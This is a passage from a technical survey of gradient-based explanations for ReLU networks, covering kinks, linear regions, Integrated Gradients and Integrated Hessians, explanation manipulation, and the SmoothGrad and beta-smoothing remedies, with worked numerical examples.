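where E is the average over the input distribution. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. The NeuralSens package of Pizarroso and colleagues calculates this kind of average over a dataset, along with the mean and standard deviation of each derivative.

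If the inputs have a density, isolated kinks do not affect ν_i, because changing a function on a set of zero volume does not change its integral. For F with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 when x1 is larger, 0 when x2 is larger, and undefined on the line x1 = x2, which has probability zero. The first two cases each have probability 1/2, so ν_1 = 1/2. The softplus version gives 0.414 with β = 10 and 0.490 with β = 100, so smoothing here moves ν_1 away from its correct value for F.

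The argument fails when many data points share an exact value. Suppose that x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and that x2 is exactly 0 in 90% of records and uniform between 0 and 1 in the rest. Software using the three-unit network for F gives:

| Input | True average squared derivative | Computed average |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| x2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

When x2 = 0, the true derivative with respect to x2 is 0, but the software returns −1, whose square is 1. The two inputs therefore appear equally important, even though one has an average 19 times the other's. This case is extreme because it requires two units with kinks at exactly the most common value, but sparse data with zero biases can produce it.

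Kinks still matter when second derivatives are averaged. For F, automatic differentiation returns a second derivative of 0 with respect to x1 everywhere. For F_β with uniform inputs, the average second derivative is 0.861 at β = 10 and 0.986 at β = 100, and it approaches 1 as β grows. The average for F misses the curvature because all of it lies on the line x1 = x2.

### Why a significance test assumes smoothness

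Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, use the average squared derivative to test whether an input has any effect on the quantity being predicted. A network fitted to noisy data usually gives even an irrelevant input a small non-zero derivative, so the test requires an estimate of how large the average would typically be by chance. They derive this for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. For large samples, the statistic behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables.

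Their test needs smoothness because it concerns the derivative of the unknown true function, not because of the missing derivative at zero. The network's slopes must therefore approach the true slopes as the sample grows. A limit on curvature ensures this, but accurate predictions alone do not, as the example of a small, fast ripple showed.

To see why in one dimension, suppose that the difference between the network and the true function never exceeds ε in absolute value, and that the second derivative of this difference never exceeds M. If the slopes differ by p at some point, the difference in slope takes at least a distance p/M to fall to zero on each side. Over that stretch, the difference between the functions changes by at least p²/M. It can change by at most 2ε in total, so

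p ≤ √(2εM)

With M = 2, a prediction error of at most 0.01 limits the slope error to 0.2, and a prediction error of at most 0.0001 limits it to 0.02.

ReLU networks have no finite M, so they can contain a zigzag version of the ripple. With slopes of 10 and −10, the zigzag would add about 100 to the average squared derivative. The average still exists for a ReLU network and can help to rank inputs, but Horel and Giesecke's proof does not justify the test's significance levels for such a network.

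### How far the complaint stands

The missing derivative at zero is a weak objection to using ReLU with continuous inputs in 32-bit or 64-bit precision, because the computed gradient is almost always the true one. The objection is reasonable when the data contain exact zeros or ties, when a path for Integrated Gradients runs along a kink, or when the network runs in 16-bit precision.

A user can check for the problem by computing the gradient with ReLU′(0) = 0 and again with ReLU′(0) = 1. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, the results are 0 and 2, and the difference reveals the error. Matching results suggest, but do not prove, that the gradient is correct. Ties in max pooling need a separate check because changing ReLU′(0) does not affect how the library breaks them.

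Adding a very small random change to the input, large enough not to be lost to rounding, almost certainly moves it off the kinks. At (1, 0), this gives the correct gradient of F. At (0.5, 0.5), the derivative now exists, but it is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the explanation still depends on which side of the kink the input falls on.

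## How ReLU gradients jump between linear regions

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps where two pieces meet. A saliency map therefore describes the network exactly in a small area around the input, but an almost identical input on the other side of a border can have a very different map.

### One gradient for each region

At almost every input, each ReLU unit is either active, with slope 1, or inactive, with slope 0. All inputs with the same pattern of active and inactive units share one formula:

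f(x) = W_K D_(K−1) W_(K−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1 x + c

Here D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in hidden layer k and a 0 for each inactive one, and c is the combined effect of the biases. The formula is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, so its gradient is the same for every input with that activation pattern. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function.

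Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give a small example. A network takes an applicant's age x1 and income x2, in thousands of dollars, and computes two outputs:

approval score = ReLU(−1.7x1 + x2 + 3)

premium = ReLU(2x1 − 1.3x2 + 3)

Suppose the applicant's income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. The approval unit switches on a third of the way through this period, and the premium unit switches off after two thirds.

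| Age | Gradient of approval score | Gradient of premium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23.3 | (0, 0) | (2, −1.3) |
| 23.3 to 26.7 | (−1.7, 1) | (2, −1.3) |
| 26.7 to 30 | (−1.7, 1) | (0, 0) |

At age 23, a saliency map for the approval score shows that neither age nor income matters. At age 24, both do.

When ReLU unit j switches on, the network's gradient jumps by a_j ∇z_j, where z_j is the unit's input and a_j is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the unit's output. For F(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which is the maximum of the two inputs, the jump is 1 × (1, −1), with a length of about 1.41. The jump is always perpendicular to the border between the two regions, because the function is continuous and its two linear pieces must have equal values along that border.

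A change of pattern does not always change the gradient. In the three-unit network for F, crossing the line x2 = 0 turns one unit on and another off, and the two resulting jumps in the gradient cancel. The number of patterns is therefore only an upper limit on the number of different gradients.

### Integrated Gradients can jump too

In the running example, the gradient flips between two nearby inputs with the same output, and Integrated Gradients flips with it:

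| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0) |
| (0.49, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.51) |

Averaging the gradient along a path does not remove the jump. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.51, 0.49), x1 is larger than x2 all the way, so the average gradient is (1, 0). On the line from (0, 0) to (0.49, 0.51), x2 is larger all the way, so the average is (0, 1). The two inputs are 0.028 apart, but their attributions differ by 0.72. When the inputs are 100 times closer together, the attributions still differ by 0.71, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

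This is the negative half of the theorem by Lundstrom and colleagues on the stability of Integrated Gradients, which covers networks with ReLU or max units. Their counterexample is

G(x1, x2) = max(x2 − x1, x1 − x2)

which is the absolute difference between the inputs. With baseline (0, 0), they compare (1, 1 + ε/2) with (1, 1 − ε/2), which are a distance ε apart. On the path to the first input, x2 is larger, so the derivative with respect to x1 is −1 and the attribution to x1 is −1. On the path to the second, the derivative and the attribution are both 1. The attribution changes by 2 however small ε is.

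The proof in the appendix swaps the two signs, but the difference of 2 is correct. With ε = 0.001, the output is only 0.0005 at both inputs, but the attributions are (−1, 1.0005) and (1, −0.9995). Each pair adds up to 0.0005, as completeness requires, so checking the total would not reveal the instability.

The theorem says only that the attributions *may* fail to be Lipschitz, and the position of the baseline often decides whether they do. In both examples, the border between the regions passes through the baseline, so a tiny change in the input moves the entire path from one region to the other. Now take F with the baseline (0.2, 0), which is off the border:

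| Input | Integrated Gradients from (0.2, 0) |
|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.31, 0) |
| (0.49, 0.51) | (0.264, 0.046) |

The path to the second input is past the border only for its last eleventh, so the gradient differs only there. That share grows gradually as the input moves further across. With a single flat border, the attributions are therefore Lipschitz, although the Lipschitz constant grows as the baseline gets closer to the border.

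The worst case for Integrated Gradients is a ReLU network without biases and with an all-black baseline. The gradient is then constant along the whole path, so the attribution to input i is x_i times ∂f/∂x_i at x, and it jumps wherever that derivative jumps and x_i is not zero. If a ReLU network has only one input variable, the attribution never jumps, because completeness makes it equal to the change in the output, which is continuous.

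Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed that softplus attributions converge to those of the ReLU network as β grows, but their result applies only if almost none of the path lies on a kink. The closer the path is to a kink, the larger β must be for the attributions to match closely. At (0.51, 0.49), with baseline (0, 0), the ReLU attribution to x1 is 0.51, while the softplus attribution is 0.366 with β = 100 and 0.492 with β = 1,000.

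### Why zero volume is not enough

The borders between linear regions have zero volume, so the gradient exists at a typical input. This doesn't guarantee that a nearby input has a similar gradient, because even a short step between inputs can cross many borders. For example, 1,000 points spaced evenly between 0 and 1 have zero total length, but a step of 0.01 crosses about ten of them.

Even a single border can lie close to a noticeable share of inputs. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, 2.8% of inputs to F lie within 0.01 of the border x1 = x2. How much this matters in a real network depends on how many borders there are, how close they are to typical inputs and how much the gradient changes across them.

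### How many regions there are

A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N activation patterns. Some networks have many linear regions for their size. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a known construction that uses 3n + 4 units to compute a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth. With n = 20, 64 units produce about a million teeth. But adding a little random noise to the weights and biases removes most of this structure, so such networks are unlikely to arise by chance.

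Hanin and Rolnick prove that, with random weights and biases, the average number of regions on a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units. Under an ordinary initialisation, a unit's input changes at a moderate rate along the segment and does not oscillate much, so it usually crosses the unit's threshold only a few times. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of borders, whichever layer it is in, so adding layers does not multiply the number of borders.

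Linear regions were counted exactly in fully connected networks trained to recognise MNIST digits, along lines through the origin and a training image. The networks' test accuracy was between 95% and 98%. Before training, the number of regions on a line was almost equal to the number of units in the network. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed close to its starting value over 20 passes through the data.

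Within a linear region, each unit's input z is an affine function of x, so the distance from x to the hyperplane where z equals the unit's threshold b is |z(x) − b| / ‖∇z(x)‖. The distance to the nearest border is the smallest of these over all units. For F at (0.51, 0.49), it is 0.02/1.41, or about 0.014.

In the MNIST networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. For three hidden layers of 64 units each, this is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.001 is a step of length 0.028, which is long enough to cross the nearest border if the step points straight at it. A random step of that length usually falls short, because in 784 dimensions it moves the input only about 1/28 of its length towards any particular border. The distances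 also varied over many orders of magnitude between inputs, so some inputs are much closer to a border than average.

The number of regions along a line is a poor guide to the number in the whole input space. In a plane through three MNIST images, Hanin and Rolnick found about 40,000 regions, close to the square of the number of units. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports their later result for spaces with more dimensions. When a network has N units and at least N inputs, the upper bound on the average number of regions is of order 2^N, which is no better than the bound on the maximum. The 192-unit network has 784 inputs, so its bound is of order 2^192, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

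### Small jumps and large ones

The gradient becomes unreliable when its jumps between regions are large or when many small jumps add up over a short distance. A large number of regions does not by itself make explanations unstable. For example, a piecewise-linear approximation of x² with 1,000 equal pieces between 0 and 1 has 999 kinks, but its slope changes by only 0.002 at each. The slope is always within 0.001 of the slope of x², so the function can be treated as smooth for most purposes.

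Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much the gradient changes near real images. They moved from an image towards a slightly altered version that the network classified differently. They made this version with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient to estimate which pixel changes will most increase the network's loss. They then compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each linear region along the way, weighting each region by the length of the path inside it. The error averaged more than 250% across the images, so the gradient at the image described the network's behaviour poorly even over this small change.

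Adversarial steps are atypical because the method chooses their direction to cause a mistake. In one comparison, the line towards the adversarial image crossed 1.36 times as many linear regions per unit length, by the median, as a line in a random direction. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had up to five times fewer regions.

### Shattered gradients

Depth can make the gradients at nearby inputs almost unrelated, even when it does not increase the number of regions. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. They calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

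With one hidden layer, the gradient changes like a random walk. All the input weights in this network are 1, so increasing the input switches units on one by one, and each unit adds its own random output weight to the slope. Neighbouring inputs share most of their active units, so their gradients are similar. With 24 layers, the gradient looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a shattered gradient.

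Their explanation is based on paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that they activate the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the N units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. If the weights have variance 2/N, then each layer multiplies

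- the variance of the gradient by (N/2)(2/N) = 1
- the covariance between the two gradients by (N/4)(2/N) = 1/2

After L layers, the correlation is 1/2^L. This is about 0.001 for ten layers and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 24.

The assumption describes inputs with unrelated activation patterns, so it underestimates the correlation between gradients at very similar inputs. Two inputs in the same linear region have identical gradients at any depth. But small differences in activation patterns matter more in deeper networks. By the same calculation, if two inputs share 95% of their active units in each layer, the correlation between their gradients after L layers is 0.95^L, which is 0.29 after 24 layers and 0.08 after 50.

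The assumption also fits networks with batch normalisation better than those without it. Without batch normalisation, many units in deep layers are always active or always inactive across all inputs. These units create no borders between those inputs, so the gradients shatter less.

Residual connections slow the loss of correlation because they also pass the signal on unchanged. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the correlation falls to (3/4)^L after L layers. With batch normalisation, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. For such a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 between typical inputs, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is also scaled to a tenth.

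These results describe networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, so the formula 1/2^L should not be used to predict how stable a trained network's saliency maps are. It does show that counting regions is not enough to determine how the gradient behaves, because two networks can have the same number of regions on a line while the gradient changes slowly in one and almost at random in the other.

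### What ReLU makes exact

Piecewise linearity also helps interpretation, because the linear approximation has no error inside a region, while for a curved function such as tanh it is exact only at isolated points. The distance to the nearest border also shows how far a ReLU gradient can be trusted. At (0.9, 0.1), F equals x1 for every change of length up to 0.57, but at (0.51, 0.49) only up to 0.014. A user could report this distance with the saliency map.

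The error can grow quickly beyond the border. The gradient at (0.51, 0.49) predicts an output of 0.49 at (0.49, 0.51), but the actual output there is 0.51. This error of 0.02 is ten times that of the softplus version with β = 10.

Constant gradients also make it possible to calculate Integrated Gradients exactly. ExactLine, the algorithm of Sotoudeh and Thakur, finds every point at which the path enters a new region:

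1. In the first layer, the input to unit i changes steadily from Q_i at the start of the path to R_i at the end. It reaches zero a fraction −Q_i/(R_i − Q_i) of the way along. If this fraction lies between 0 and 1, it marks a breakpoint.
2. Between breakpoints, the first layer is affine, so the inputs to the second layer also change steadily. The algorithm repeats the calculation for the second layer within each piece, and then for every later layer.
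3. On each final piece, it calculates the gradient once, at the midpoint, and multiplies each component by the change in that input over the piece. Adding up the results gives the exact attributions.

For F with baseline (0.2, 0) and input (0.49, 0.51), the path meets the border at about (0.464, 0.464).

| Piece | Change in x1 and x2 | Gradient | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) to the border | (0.264, 0.464) | (1, 0) | (0.264, 0) |
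| The border to (0.49, 0.51) | (0.026, 0.046) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.046) |

The total is (0.264, 0.046), and the two attributions add up to 0.31, the exact change in the output.

In the worst case, the number of pieces is of order d^l for l ReLU layers with d units each. In practice, most units do not switch anywhere on the path. The algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. The algorithm needs a piecewise-linear output, such as a class score before the final softmax or sigmoid.

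### Errors in sampled attributions

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to measure the error of the usual method, which samples the gradient at equally spaced points. They tested three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a black image as the baseline. Following common practice, they first took enough samples for the attributions to sum to roughly the change in the output. They then found how many samples it took, on average, to get within 5% of the exact attributions and stay there.

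| Network | Pieces on the path | Error with the usual number of samples | Samples needed for 5% error | Samples needed with the trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

The errors of 24% to 45% show that checking the total is not enough. Errors in individual attributions can cancel, so the total can be nearly right when its division among the inputs is wrong. For example, for F with baseline (0.2, 0) and input (0.49, 0.51), a single sample at the midpoint of the path gives attributions of (0.29, 0). The total is only 6% too low, but the attribution for x2 is 0 instead of 0.046.

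In the last two columns, a few hundred samples were usually enough, even though the path had thousands of pieces. This suggests that many of the jumps are small or cancel over a long path. The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so they understate how many samples difficult images need.

The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. It needed fewer samples on average, but for some images it was less accurate than using the gradient at one end. This is possible because the gradient jumps within a step instead of changing gradually.

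These measurements date from 2019 and concern small image classifiers, so they aren't reliable estimates for much larger networks. The way to check a particular ReLU network is still to calculate the exact attributions for some test inputs, then choose enough samples to reproduce them.

### Why the Hessian is zero

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant inside each linear region, so the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, even if the function is strongly curved on a larger scale.

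This is a problem for methods that use second derivatives to measure interactions between inputs. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In F, raising x1 from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 if x2 is 0, but has no effect if x2 is 1. So the inputs interact, but ∂²F/∂x1∂x2 is zero everywhere except on the line x1 = x2, where it doesn't exist. In every ReLU network, an interaction score based on the Hessian at the input is zero for every pair of inputs wherever the Hessian exists.

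A training penalty on the size of the Hessian fails for the same reason. The penalty is zero for almost every input, whatever the weights, so it does not push training toward smaller jumps.

Adding a final sigmoid to a ReLU network makes the Hessian non-zero, but the Hessian still leaves out every kink in the network's score z. If the output is the probability p = sigmoid(z), the Hessian inside a linear region is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) times the matrix with entries (∂z/∂x_i)(∂z/∂x_j). It is non-zero only because the sigmoid is curved.

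Comparing gradients at two points detects a kink between them, but the measured rate of change depends on how far apart the points are. Between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the gradient of F changes at an average rate of 50 per unit of distance. If the points are 100 times closer together, the rate is 5,000.

A zero Hessian is therefore no evidence that the gradient is stable. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, makes the same point about the gradients used in training, which are taken with respect to the weights. For example, suppose a single unit ReLU(wx + b) is trained on one example with x = 1 and target 1, with half the squared error as the loss. At w = b = −0.001, the unit is inactive and the loss gradient is (0, 0). At w = b = 0.001, the unit is active and the gradient is (−0.998, −0.998). Proofs that rely on a Lipschitz gradient therefore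 do not apply when training switches a unit on or off. Katende notes that ReLU training may still be stable in practice, since the gradient can change smoothly as long as no unit switches.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, measure interactions by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives the attribution to input i. This attribution is itself a function of all the inputs, so a second application can divide it among them. The share of input i's attribution that goes to input j is their interaction:

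Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

for i ≠ j. The remaining share, Γ_ii, is the effect of input i on its own. All the shares together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The ordinary Hessian can miss interactions where a function is locally flat, and integrating along a path can recover them. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that computes "exclusive or", whose output is high when exactly one of two binary inputs is on. The function is flat around all four possible inputs, so the Hessian is close to zero at each of them. Integrated Hessians also covers the curved area between them and finds a negative interaction when both inputs are on. Integrated Gradients alone gives each input zero attribution whether both are on or both are off.

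For a ReLU network, however, the formula still gives zero because the second derivative it integrates is zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU with softplus after training, without changing the weights. The change in slope at each kink then appears as a narrow peak in the second derivative, which contributes to the integral. Networks with smooth activations such as GELU need no replacement.

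F shows when this works:

| Path | Formula applied to ReLU | Softplus, β = 10 | Softplus, β = 100 | Limit for large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) to (0.49, 0.51), across the border | 0 | −0.070 | −0.060 | −0.058 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 1), along the border | 0 | −0.625 | −6.25 | None |

On the first path, the interaction found with softplus is also present in the ReLU network. The ReLU attribution to x1 changes gradually with x2, because x2 affects where the path crosses the border. Applying Integrated Gradients directly to that attribution gives −0.058, the same as the softplus limit. The formula gives zero only because its derivation moves a derivative inside an integral, which requires continuous second derivatives, which the ReLU network lacks.

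On the second path, the interaction is −β/16, so its size depends on the user's choice of β. With β = 100, its magnitude is 6.25, although the output changes by only 1. The effect of x1 on its own grows by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total is still correct. The ReLU network has no corresponding interaction value to recover, because its attributions jump at this input.

A smaller β makes the calculation easier but moves the surrogate further from the original network. For a single softplus unit with d inputs, Janizek and colleagues derive a bound on the number of samples needed that grows as dβ²/ε, where ε is the permitted error. In experiments with random networks of five and ten hidden layers, a smaller β also reduced the number of samples needed, especially in the deeper network.

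Janizek and colleagues justify replacing ReLU with softplus by citing a proof that this changes the outputs and first-order attributions very little. This is true only if β is large enough given the distance to the nearest kinks. At (0.51, 0.49), softplus with β = 10 changes the gradient of F from (1, 0) to (0.55, 0.45).

Tests on artificial data suggest Integrated Hessians can still find the right interactions. Janizek and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a sum of 20 pairwise interactions, such as products or maxima. They then replaced the interactions with noise one at a time, in each method's order of importance, and retrained the network after each step. A good ranking makes the error rise quickly. Integrated Hessians did better than the other methods except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which did equally well but takes far more computation.

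It was less reliable for individual predictions when the interactions had kinks. In a separate test with tanh networks, the rank correlation between the measured and true interactions was 0.991 for products but only 0.313 for maxima and minima. The ordinary Hessian, multiplied by the inputs, scored 0.008 for products and −0.086 for maxima and minima. Tanh is already smooth, so the 0.313 did not come from replacing ReLU. A network that learns a maximum accurately has to concentrate its curvature near the line where the inputs are equal, whichever activation it uses.

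## Smoothing the explanation after training

A user can smooth a jumpy saliency map without retraining the network. Only the calculation of the explanation changes, so the network's predictions stay the same. Smoothing makes explanations harder to manipulate, but the smoothed explanation describes a smoother function than the one the network computes.

### Manipulating an explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017) that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter its explanation while the prediction stays the same. Their changes disrupted the explanation without steering it towards a particular result.

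Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new explanation in advance. Given an image x, a network output g(x), an explanation h(x) and a target map t, they searched for an altered image a that minimises

‖h(a) − t‖² + γ‖g(a) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second penalises any change in the output, and γ sets the balance between them. When h is a gradient, gradient descent on this sum needs the network's second derivatives, which are zero for ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the search on a softplus copy of the network, usually raising β from 10 to 100, and then tested the altered image on the original ReLU network.

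They ran the search on 100 random ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, using the image classifier VGG-16. The methods included the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a relevance score back through the layers by its own rules. In one example, a barely altered photograph of a dog received the explanation of a photograph of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001, so a stable prediction does not mean that the explanation is stable. The search also worked on three other architectures.

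### The role of curvature

The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to change the gradient's direction while keeping the output fixed must move along this surface to a point where it has a different orientation. The attacker can move a shorter distance if the surface curves more sharply.

For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the weights and on the smallest gradient length nearby. This is a version of the general curvature bound that covers only the gradient's direction.

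In the running example, the inputs with F = 0.51 form a right-angled corner at (0.51, 0.51). The gradient turns by 90 degrees between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). The softplus version F_β rounds off the corner, and the tightest part of the curve has radius √2/β. With β = 10, this radius is 0.14, and the gradient turns by 11 degrees between the same two inputs. With β = 1, it turns by about 1 degree.

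Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem proves that a smaller β lowers the upper limit on the change in the explanation, provided that C stays the same. This is weaker than their conclusion that a smaller β provably makes explanations more robust.

### SmoothGrad and beta-smoothing

Smilkov and colleagues introduced the most widely used remedy in *SmoothGrad* (2017). The method adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting gradients:

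(1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x + z_i)

Each z_i is a vector of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The paper recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of input values and finds little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Bacha and George (2025) still used 10% noise and 50 copies in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed beta-smoothing, which replaces every ReLU with softplus while computing the explanation and leaves the weights unchanged. They found that a β of about 1 works well. Janizek and colleagues made the same replacement to measure interactions, but they needed curvature to integrate, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to limit it.

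Beta-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies. If the explanation method also averages gradients, the two counts multiply, so applying SmoothGrad with 50 copies to Integrated Gradients with 200 steps takes 10,000 gradients.

For a single ReLU unit, the two methods are closely related. The gradient of ReLU(w · x) is w where the unit is active and zero elsewhere, so averaging over noisy inputs gives w times the probability that the unit is active. Suppose that the noise along the direction of w has the density

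p(ε) = β / (exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))²

This is a logistic distribution, which is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.7/β. The probability that the unit is active is then the sigmoid of β(w · x)/‖w‖. The average gradient is therefore exactly the gradient of a softplus unit with parameter β/‖w‖.

The published proof uses independent logistic noise for each input and assumes that the noise's component along w is also logistic. A weighted sum of logistic variables is generally not logistic, so with this noise the result is exact only if w has a single non-zero entry. Otherwise, it is a close approximation.

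The theorem does not extend to deeper networks. Noise at the input moves all the units together, while beta-smoothing treats each unit separately. Dombrowski and colleagues still found that the two methods gave visually similar maps.

On manipulated images, lowering β or raising σ brought back the original explanation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly. In tests with 100 such attacks per method, the smoothed explanations ended up further from their targets than the unsmoothed ones, although the changes to the images were as large or larger. SmoothGrad and beta-smoothing gave about the same protection. However, most attacks on beta-smoothed explanations ran for 500 steps or fewer, compared with 1,500 for most attacks on unsmoothed explanations, so the shorter search may explain part of the difference.

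### Why a bounded slope is enough

SmoothGrad turns a Lipschitz function into one with a Lipschitz gradient. Let f be a network with Lipschitz constant L, and define the blurred network as its average output over noisy inputs:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)]

Since f is Lipschitz, its gradient exists at almost every noisy input and is never longer than L. This allows the derivative to move inside the average:

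∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + z)]

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of copies grows, so it estimates the exact gradient of the blurred network.

To see that this gradient is Lipschitz, write the average as an integral over the noisy inputs v = x + z:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(v) φ_σ(v − x) dv

where φ_σ is the density of the noise. Here x appears only in the density, which is smooth, so differentiating with respect to x requires no derivative of f. The result is known as Stein's lemma:

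∇f_σ(x) = E[z f(x + z)] / σ²

Now compare two inputs x and y. For any vector u of length 1,

u · (∇f_σ(x) − ∇f_σ(y)) = E[(u · z)(f(x + z) − f(y + z))] / σ²

The difference between the two outputs is at most L‖x − y‖ for every z, and the average size of u · z is less than σ. Therefore

‖∇f_σ(x) − ∇f_σ(y)‖ ≤ (L/σ)‖x − y‖

*On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) proves this bound. The average size of u · z is √(2/π)σ, which tightens the bound to 0.80L/σ. The absolute value function reaches this value at zero, so the bound can't be improved further in general.

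The proof requires only that f is Lipschitz and doesn't use its curvature. A ReLU network with finite weights is Lipschitz, so blurring it gives a function with a Lipschitz gradient. For F, L = 1, so σ = 0.1 gives a bound of 10 on how fast the gradient changes. The next table compares two inputs that are 0.0283 apart.

| Function | Gradient at (0.51, 0.49) | Gradient at (0.49, 0.51) | Change | Limit from L/σ |
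|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | None |
| F blurred with σ = 0.01 | (0.921, 0.079) | (0.079, 0.921) | 1.19 | 2.83 |
| F blurred with σ = 0.1 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.159 | 0.283 |

If the inputs are 100 times closer together, the change for σ = 0.1 falls to 0.0016, while for F it is still 1.41.

This bound also grows more slowly with the weight norms than the curvature bound for softplus does. With ten layers of norm 2, L is at most 1,024, so the bound is about 10,000 when σ = 0.1. For the same weights, the layerwise softplus formula with β = 10 gives 5.2 million because it squares many of the norms.

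The Lipschitz condition is necessary for SmoothGrad to estimate the blurred network's gradient. For example, JumpReLU's slopes do not reflect the jump at its threshold. With a threshold of 1 and σ = 0.1, averaging the slopes at x = 1 gives 0.5, but the blurred function has slope 4.5 there because blurring spreads the jump over nearby inputs.

Even for Lipschitz networks, the guarantee can be too weak for images. For a barely visible change of length 0.28 to a 32×32 colour image, the bound with σ = 0.1 limits the change in the gradient to 2.8L, but any two gradients differ by at most 2L anyway. The robustness that Dombrowski and colleagues measured on larger images therefore does not follow from this bound.

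### Sampling error and invalid inputs

The bound applies to the average over all possible noise, not to the average of 50 copies. The Lipschitz constant L also limits the sampling error, whose root-mean-square length is at most L/√n for n independent copies, or 0.14L for 50.

For F at (0.51, 0.49) with σ = 0.1, each copy's gradient is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With 50 copies, the first component of the average gradient has a typical error of 0.07. Its true value changes by only 0.11 when the input moves to (0.49, 0.51), so two SmoothGrad maps can differ noticeably from the random draws alone. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 copies. Using the same draws for both inputs makes the comparison more accurate, but the map still jumps slightly whenever a copy crosses a kink.

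Noise can also push inputs outside their valid range. For example, Gaussian noise makes a black pixel negative half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error "inherent noise" and measures it by the probability of leaving the valid range. It finds values as high as 12.6%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version that keeps every noisy image within the range. Clipping the pixel values does this and preserves the stability bound, because each gradient in the average still has length at most L. But the average is then not exactly the gradient of a blurred network.

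### The surrogate objection

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes the network in use rather than a surrogate. Both remedies explain a surrogate, so they may achieve stability by describing the wrong function.

At (0.51, 0.49), a small change in x2 has no effect on F, and the correct gradient is (1, 0). SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives (0.556, 0.444), so x2 appears to matter almost as much as x1. At (0.9, 0.1), far from the kink, SmoothGrad gives (1, 0) to three decimal places.

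Reducing σ shrinks the region where the explanation is wrong but does not reduce the largest error. However small σ is, SmoothGrad gives almost (0.5, 0.5) right next to the kink, about 0.71 away from the true gradient. Ye and Farnia state a bound on this error proportional to σ, but such a bound requires a Lipschitz gradient, so it cannot hold for every ReLU network.

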